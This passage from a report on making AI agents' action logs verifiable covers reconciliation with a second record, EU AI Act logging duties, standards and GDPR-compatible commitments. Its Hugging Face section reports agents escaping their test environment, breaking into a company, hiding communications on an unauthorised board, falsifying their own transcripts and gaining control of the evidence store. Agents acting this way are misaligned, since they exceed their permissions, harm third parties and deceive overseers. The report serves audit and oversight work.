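Reconciliation requires a second writer, and its value depends on how much that writer records. Zhao and colleagues want each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. The comparison should run in both directions. Checking that every email in the agent's log also appears in the gateway's would find invented emails, but it would miss the fourth email in their case, which is absent from the agent's log.

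Sequence numbers work best when one party assigns them and another records them. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used numbers its own rows, which protects against later deletion but not against a writer that skips an action. If the outside gateway in the constructed case numbered every command, and the employer's log went from 41 to 43, the auditor would know to ask for command 42. The auditor could also compare the gateway's latest number with the last one in the log to find any commands missing from the end.

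A heartbeat is a message that the agent or recorder must send at fixed intervals. Figuera suggests requiring agents to collect regular receipts from a chosen set of services, but hasn't specified how this would work. Like checkpoints sent on a fixed schedule, heartbeats would reveal an interruption, but they would do little to expose an agent that sent each one on time and took unrecorded actions in between.

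The most practical step for the employer may be to make a narrower claim that a gateway's log can support. If an outside network provider recorded every connection on the server's only route to the internet, its log could support the claim that the server contacted only the package registry, regardless of what the harness logged. But the provider's log wouldn't show whether the agent had deleted a file on the server, and it would cover the second server only if that server used the same route.

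### The records of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several groups then tried to work out what the agents had done, but none had a complete record.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Its investigators rebuilt these actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside sandbox and matched them with the company's platform logs. This reconciled records from two writers, but one of them was a machine that the agents had taken over. The agents had encrypted some of what they sent, and the investigators deciphered most of it. Neither set of logs would show how many actions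 the investigators failed to recover.

The most detailed account of the agents' side is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI supplied all of their main evidence:

- about 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files;
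- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and written reasoning of one agent.

The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI also set the period they would study. It told them it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and they found no sign that it had.

At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find who wrote only three of them among the transcripts. With such a small sample, the true share was probably between 4% and 48%. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%. Without this comparison, the investigators might have assumed that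 the transcripts covered nearly all of the activity.

OpenAI responded by searching for agents that had used the board and supplying 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR repeated the test and concluded that the agents in the larger set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

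These percentages cover only activity that left a trace on the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both datasets, and sampling messages wouldn't reveal the omission. The investigators found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, but judged this to be a small minority of the traffic.

Some of the evidence was beyond recovery in the time available:

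- Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset, and some ended early.
- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified, so that the recorded action or result differed from the real one.
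- By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, and it found no successful attempt to delete messages from the board, but it couldn't rule out deletion or subtler falsification. Two assumptions from the formal model had failed or come close to failing, because the agents had invented entries in their own records and had been in a position to alter the record used to check those entries.

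The amount of evidence also led to omissions. Nobody could read all 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of words, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to search them. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time.

People outside both companies had smaller records that OpenAI didn't control. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat intelligence team describes two public repositories where the agents had stored their working files. The team catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510. The uploads covered about eight and a half hours of a roughly 108-hour campaign, but they included actual commands and stolen files from that period that the team could study.

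An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence of activity from before the period METR examined. He says OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report, says the probing appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described in August. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event. The report also says OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public.

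## What do logging and privacy rules require of these records?

METR's investigators could learn about the Hugging Face intrusion only from the records that OpenAI had kept. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep records for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. The coding agent in the constructed case only updates dependencies, so the Act's logging rules probably wouldn't apply to it. They would apply if the same employer used an agent to rank job applicants.

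### Three articles of the AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, only remote biometric identification systems have a more specific list. They must log when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

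Article 19 requires the company that supplies the system, which the Act calls the provider, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control. Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system, the deployer. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise, and the European Commission's *Article 26* names data-protection law in particular. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

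None of the three articles requires a signature, a hash chain or an outside witness. A plaintext file that the operator can edit seems to satisfy the wording of Article 12, as long as the system automatically writes the right events to it. The Act's separate cybersecurity requirements may give a company reason to protect the file, but protecting it would not by itself let an outsider verify it.

The retention rule also covers only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. A mail gateway's delivery log or a network provider's list of connections comes from a different system, so these articles may not require anyone to keep it, even though it can reveal an omission in the agent's log. Six months is also short for a dispute, since an applicant who complains eight months after a rejection could find that the employer has lawfully deleted the agent's log.

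Zhao and colleagues point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. Many serious failures, it says, come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. If the hiring agent ranks an applicant last and a manager accepts the ranking unread, a log of tool calls would look normal. Article 12 may already require more than such a log, depending on how it is interpreted, but no court has ruled on this because the duty doesn't apply yet.

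### When the duties start

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

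Some systems will be exempt for longer. A vendor that has lawfully put one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An agent whose vendor replaces the underlying AI model every few months might lose this exemption quickly, but it isn't clear which updates will count as significant.

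Existing product law may also replace some of the duties. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where that law gives equal protection, and it may then limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, for the products it covers. Machinery now falls under its own regulation, which the Commission must amend to reflect the same requirements.

### Inspections by the AI Office

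The Act provides for some outside checking, but mostly after something has gone wrong. The amendment makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems built by the same company or corporate group that developed the underlying model. That could include a vendor whose hiring agent runs on its own model. An employer that only uses the agent remains under its national authority.

The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, demand explanations, appoint independent auditors and order a company to retain data. A company may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it defies an order. Giving the office incorrect or misleading information can also lead to a fine.

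These powers make lying about a log riskier, but they don't make the log easier to verify. An order to retain data can't restore entries the company has already deleted, and an inspector who copies an unsigned file learns only what it contained that day.

### Standards, drafts and certificates

Technical standards could fill in what the Act leaves open. The two most relevant are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The published scope of ISO/IEC 24970 covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues described standards bodies as still drafting guidance on logging.

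Following a finished standard would be voluntary. But if a system meets a European standard, authorities presume that it also meets the parts of the Act the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, so meeting a draft isn't enough.

Second-hand accounts of these texts can be unreliable. The August version of Sharif's Agent Audit Trail came out three weeks after the amendment took effect, but still gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty. The draft also wrongly states that Article 12 requires logging to conform to recognised standards, and misdescribes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes. Its claim that a hash chain meets the record-integrity requirements of prEN 18229-1 therefore needs checking against the European text.

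The clearest requirement for tamper evidence comes from AIMS, the IETF working group's draft on agent authorization. Its logging section is meant to let people reconstruct an agent's behavior and permissions afterwards, and it specifies that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". Zhao and colleagues explain that a "MUST" in an Internet-Draft binds people who implement that draft but creates no legal duty. The requirement also doesn't specify who should be able to detect tampering. If only the operator can check a hash chain against an earlier copy, nobody else can tell whether it has been altered.

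AIMS leaves the policy and the criteria for judging compliance to each deployment. In its 2026 list of risks for agents, OWASP, a security non-profit, asks for logs to include an action's arguments. AIMS's minimum audit fields do not include them.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to invite comments on a possible project. The paper includes questions about how organisations could log agents' actions verifiably and connect them to a person's authorization. It sets no requirements. The draft NIST AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. An auditor could use such documentation to identify the model named in a log, but not the version of the harness, the tools or the approval step.

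In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Either of these private certifications might show that the employer had a procedure for protecting logs, but it wouldn't show that the log for a given day is complete.

| Kind of rule | Example | Force | Tamper-evident logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
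| Law | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding on companies in scope, from 2027 or 2028 | Not required |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, once finished | Voluntary, with possible legal benefits | Depends on the final texts |
| Internet-Draft | AIMS | Binding only on those who choose to implement it | Required |
| Agency guidance | NIST's drafts and concept paper | Voluntary | An open question in the concept paper |
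| Private certification | SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever customers and contracts demand | Depends on the controls examined |

A company that wants verifiable logs before 2028 will therefore mostly have to write the requirement into its contracts. An industry format such as TRACE can help with the wording, but it has no legal force of its own.

### Keeping a record and deleting what it contains

The hiring agent's log would contain applicants' names, phone numbers and work histories, along with the name of each manager who approved a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much of this the employer may collect and how long it may keep it, and gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. The amended AI Act leaves these rules in place.

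The right to erasure has exceptions that reduce the conflict between the two laws. They cover data that a company must process under a legal obligation and data needed for legal claims. During the first six months, an applicant probably couldn't force the employer to delete a log that the AI Act requires it to keep. The employer has a much weaker case for keeping the log after that, or for keeping details that never needed to be in it.

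The technical conflict is harder to resolve, because the GDPR may require the employer to delete data from an append-only log, which is useful only if nobody can delete anything from it unnoticed.

### Why a hash doesn't hide a phone number

A common approach is to log hashes instead of the data. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records, stores their hashes, and states that a hash of the full content "cannot be reversed". Nobody can run the hash function backwards, but if the content is only a phone number, someone can recover it by hashing possible numbers until one matches.

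A ten-digit number has 10 billion possible values. A computer that tries a billion a second can hash all of them in ten seconds and find the one that matches the hash in the log. The same attack works on dates of birth, salaries, email addresses from a known list, and short commands. It also works when the number is inside a larger record, if the attacker can guess the other fields. Canonical JSON makes this slightly easier, because the attacker doesn't have to guess how the record was formatted.

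The remedy is to hash the value together with a salt, a random number created for that value alone:

```
c = H(r || value)
```

If `r` has 128 random bits and stays secret, an attacker has to guess both `r` and the phone number. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values of `r`. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all against a single phone number would take about 10^22 years.

The salt has to stay secret, because an attacker who can read it still needs only ten seconds to recover a phone number from its hash. Websites, by contrast, usually store a password's salt beside its hash, to prevent attackers from preparing a table of hashes in advance. Each value also needs its own salt, because otherwise two records with the same phone number would have the same hash, and anyone could see that they concern the same person.

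### Salted commitments and selected fields

The salted hash `c` is a commitment, because the operator can't later find another value and salt that give the same `c`. The operator puts `c` into the signed log and keeps the value and salt in an ordinary database. To prove what it logged, the operator gives the value and salt to the auditor, who recomputes the hash.

An operator can commit to each field separately, so that it can disclose one without the others. For the email to `press@example.net`, with 128-bit salts and field names included, the record might be:

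```
c_1 = H(r_1 || "tool: send_email")
c_2 = H(r_2 || "to: press@example.net")
c_3 = H(r_3 || "body: ...")
record hash = H(c_1 || c_2 || c_3)
```

The gateway signs the record hash. If the auditor needs only the recipient, the operator discloses `r_2` and the text of the second field, along with the commitments `c_1` and `c_3`. The auditor recomputes `c_2` and then the record hash, and checks the gateway's signature. The body of the email stays hidden, and the auditor can't test guesses about it against `c_3`, because `r_3` is still secret. SD-JWT, an IETF format for signed tokens, uses the same idea.

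Selective disclosure lets the operator choose what the auditor sees, so the operator could mislead the auditor by leaving something out. For example, an email might have a fourth field that blind-copies someone else. The auditor should therefore know in advance which fields each type of record contains, and insist on seeing every field the agreed test needs.

Salts also make records harder to compare. If the model provider and the gateway both store a plain hash of the same command, an auditor can see that the hashes match without reading the command. If each party uses its own salt, the commitments differ and the auditor has to see the command to compare them. The first party could send its salt with the call so that the next party produces the same commitment, but then both have to protect the salt.

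### Encrypting to the owner

If a record holds only a commitment, somebody has to store the contents separately. Encrypted contents can be kept in the record itself, as in Sello's receipts, and anyone can still check the signature and the record's place in the log without reading the contents.

In Sello, one private key opens every receipt, so the owner takes a risk by sharing it with an auditor. It would be better to encrypt each record with its own key, and then encrypt that key to the owner. The owner could then release only the keys to the disputed records.

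Encryption protects a public log only until a key leaks or the method becomes breakable, and someone can copy the log today and wait for that to happen. A salted commitment exposes much less, because the log doesn't contain the phone number, even in encrypted form.

### Deleting by destroying a key

Separate keys also allow a kind of deletion. Suppose an applicant's phone number is in record 812, and the employer agrees to erase it:

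1. When the recorder wrote record 812, it encrypted the contents with a new random key, hashed the encrypted version and added that hash to the tree.
2. It kept the key in a separate database that allows deletion.
3. To erase the record, the employer destroys the key and every backup of it.

The encrypted contents can stay where they are. The signature, the inclusion proof and the witness's checkpoints still verify, because they cover only the encrypted version. The auditor can tell that record 812 existed, when it entered the log and which records came before and after it, but not what it contained. Commitments work the same way if the employer destroys the salt and the value.

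Nobody can prove that they have destroyed every copy of a key. A security chip that never releases the key makes copying harder, but the employer could have saved the contents before encrypting them. The employer also has to decide what each key covers. If one key covers a whole session, destroying it would erase evidence about hundreds of unrelated actions. If a record concerns two applicants and only one asks for erasure, the employer has to decide whether to destroy the key to that record.

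Sharif instead proposes replacing the deleted record with a "tombstone". The tombstone keeps the record's identifier, its time and its link to the previous record, and adds the reason for the deletion and the original record's hash. The next record in the chain also contains that hash, so the auditor can confirm that the tombstone is in the original record's position.

With the original gone, though, the auditor can't recompute its hash. The employer could change the time on the tombstone to any moment between the neighbouring records, or relabel a delegation as an ordinary tool call, and the check would still pass. The original signature remains in the tombstone, but nobody can verify it without the text it covered. Sharif also recommends keeping an unsalted hash of the full content so that the employer can prove the content once existed. If that content was a short message containing a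 phone number, someone may still be able to recover the number from the hash after the message is erased. The draft seems to address this risk only partly, by telling companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form".

| Method | Who can learn the contents before deletion | What is still checkable after deletion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Anyone who can guess them | Whether a guess is right | Short or predictable data is easy to guess |
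| Salted commitment | Anyone given the value and salt | That a record existed, its position and its latest possible time | The operator can "lose" the salt |
| Encryption with a key per record | Anyone given the key | The same, plus the length of the contents | Hidden copies of the key |
| Tombstone | Anyone who can read the record | That a record was deleted, and its place in the chain | The operator supplies the reason |

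All of these methods give a dishonest operator an excuse to destroy evidence. An employer that wants to hide the connection to 203.0.113.7 could destroy the key to that record and cite an erasure request. It would help if every deletion produced a signed record of the time, the position of the deleted entry and the legal reason, and if someone outside the employer had to approve the deletion. The employer should also stop deleting relevant records once it knows of a dispute. A claim can't be settled if the only record that could settle it has already been destroyed.

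### What data-protection authorities advise

European data protection authorities have long treated hashing as pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person but doesn't make it anonymous. Their joint working party took this view in *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* and warned that someone who knows the range of possible inputs can hash them all to find which one produced a given hash. Spain's authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor examined the problem in a 2019 paper, *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique*.

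On append-only ledgers, the French authority CNIL advised in *Solutions for a responsible use of the blockchain in the context of personal data* (2018) that personal data should preferably go onto a blockchain only as a commitment or, failing that, as a hash made with a secret key or as encrypted data. CNIL considers that destroying the secret brings a company closer to the effect of erasure, but does not call the two equivalent. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025*, released for consultation in April 2025, advise against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data-protection principles.

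The advice is about blockchains, but the reasoning applies to any log whose entries cannot be deleted. It supports the design of Agent Flight Recorder, which keeps even the encrypted contents off the blockchain.

Whether a hash counts as personal data can also depend on who has it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. A witness that stores only the root of a hash tree, and can't identify anyone from it, is therefore much less likely to be holding personal data than the employer, which has the records and the salts.

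### What metadata still reveals

Even when the contents of the records are perfectly hidden, a reader of the log can still see the records' times, number and sizes, and often the names of the services involved. If an employee's personal agent contacts a fertility clinic's booking service every second Tuesday, the reader learns a good deal about the employee without decrypting anything. Sharif's draft recommends an agent identifier that survives restarts. This helps an auditor follow one agent across sessions, but if the agent works for only one person, it also lets a reader of the log track that person.

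Even a witness can tell how busy the agent was from the size of the log. If the log had 48,210 entries at noon and 48,900 an hour later, the agent and its recorders produced 690 entries in that hour. An operator could send checkpoints less often, but that would give it longer to rewrite recent entries. It could also add dummy entries to hide the real number, but an auditor checking for missing records would need a way to tell which entries were real.
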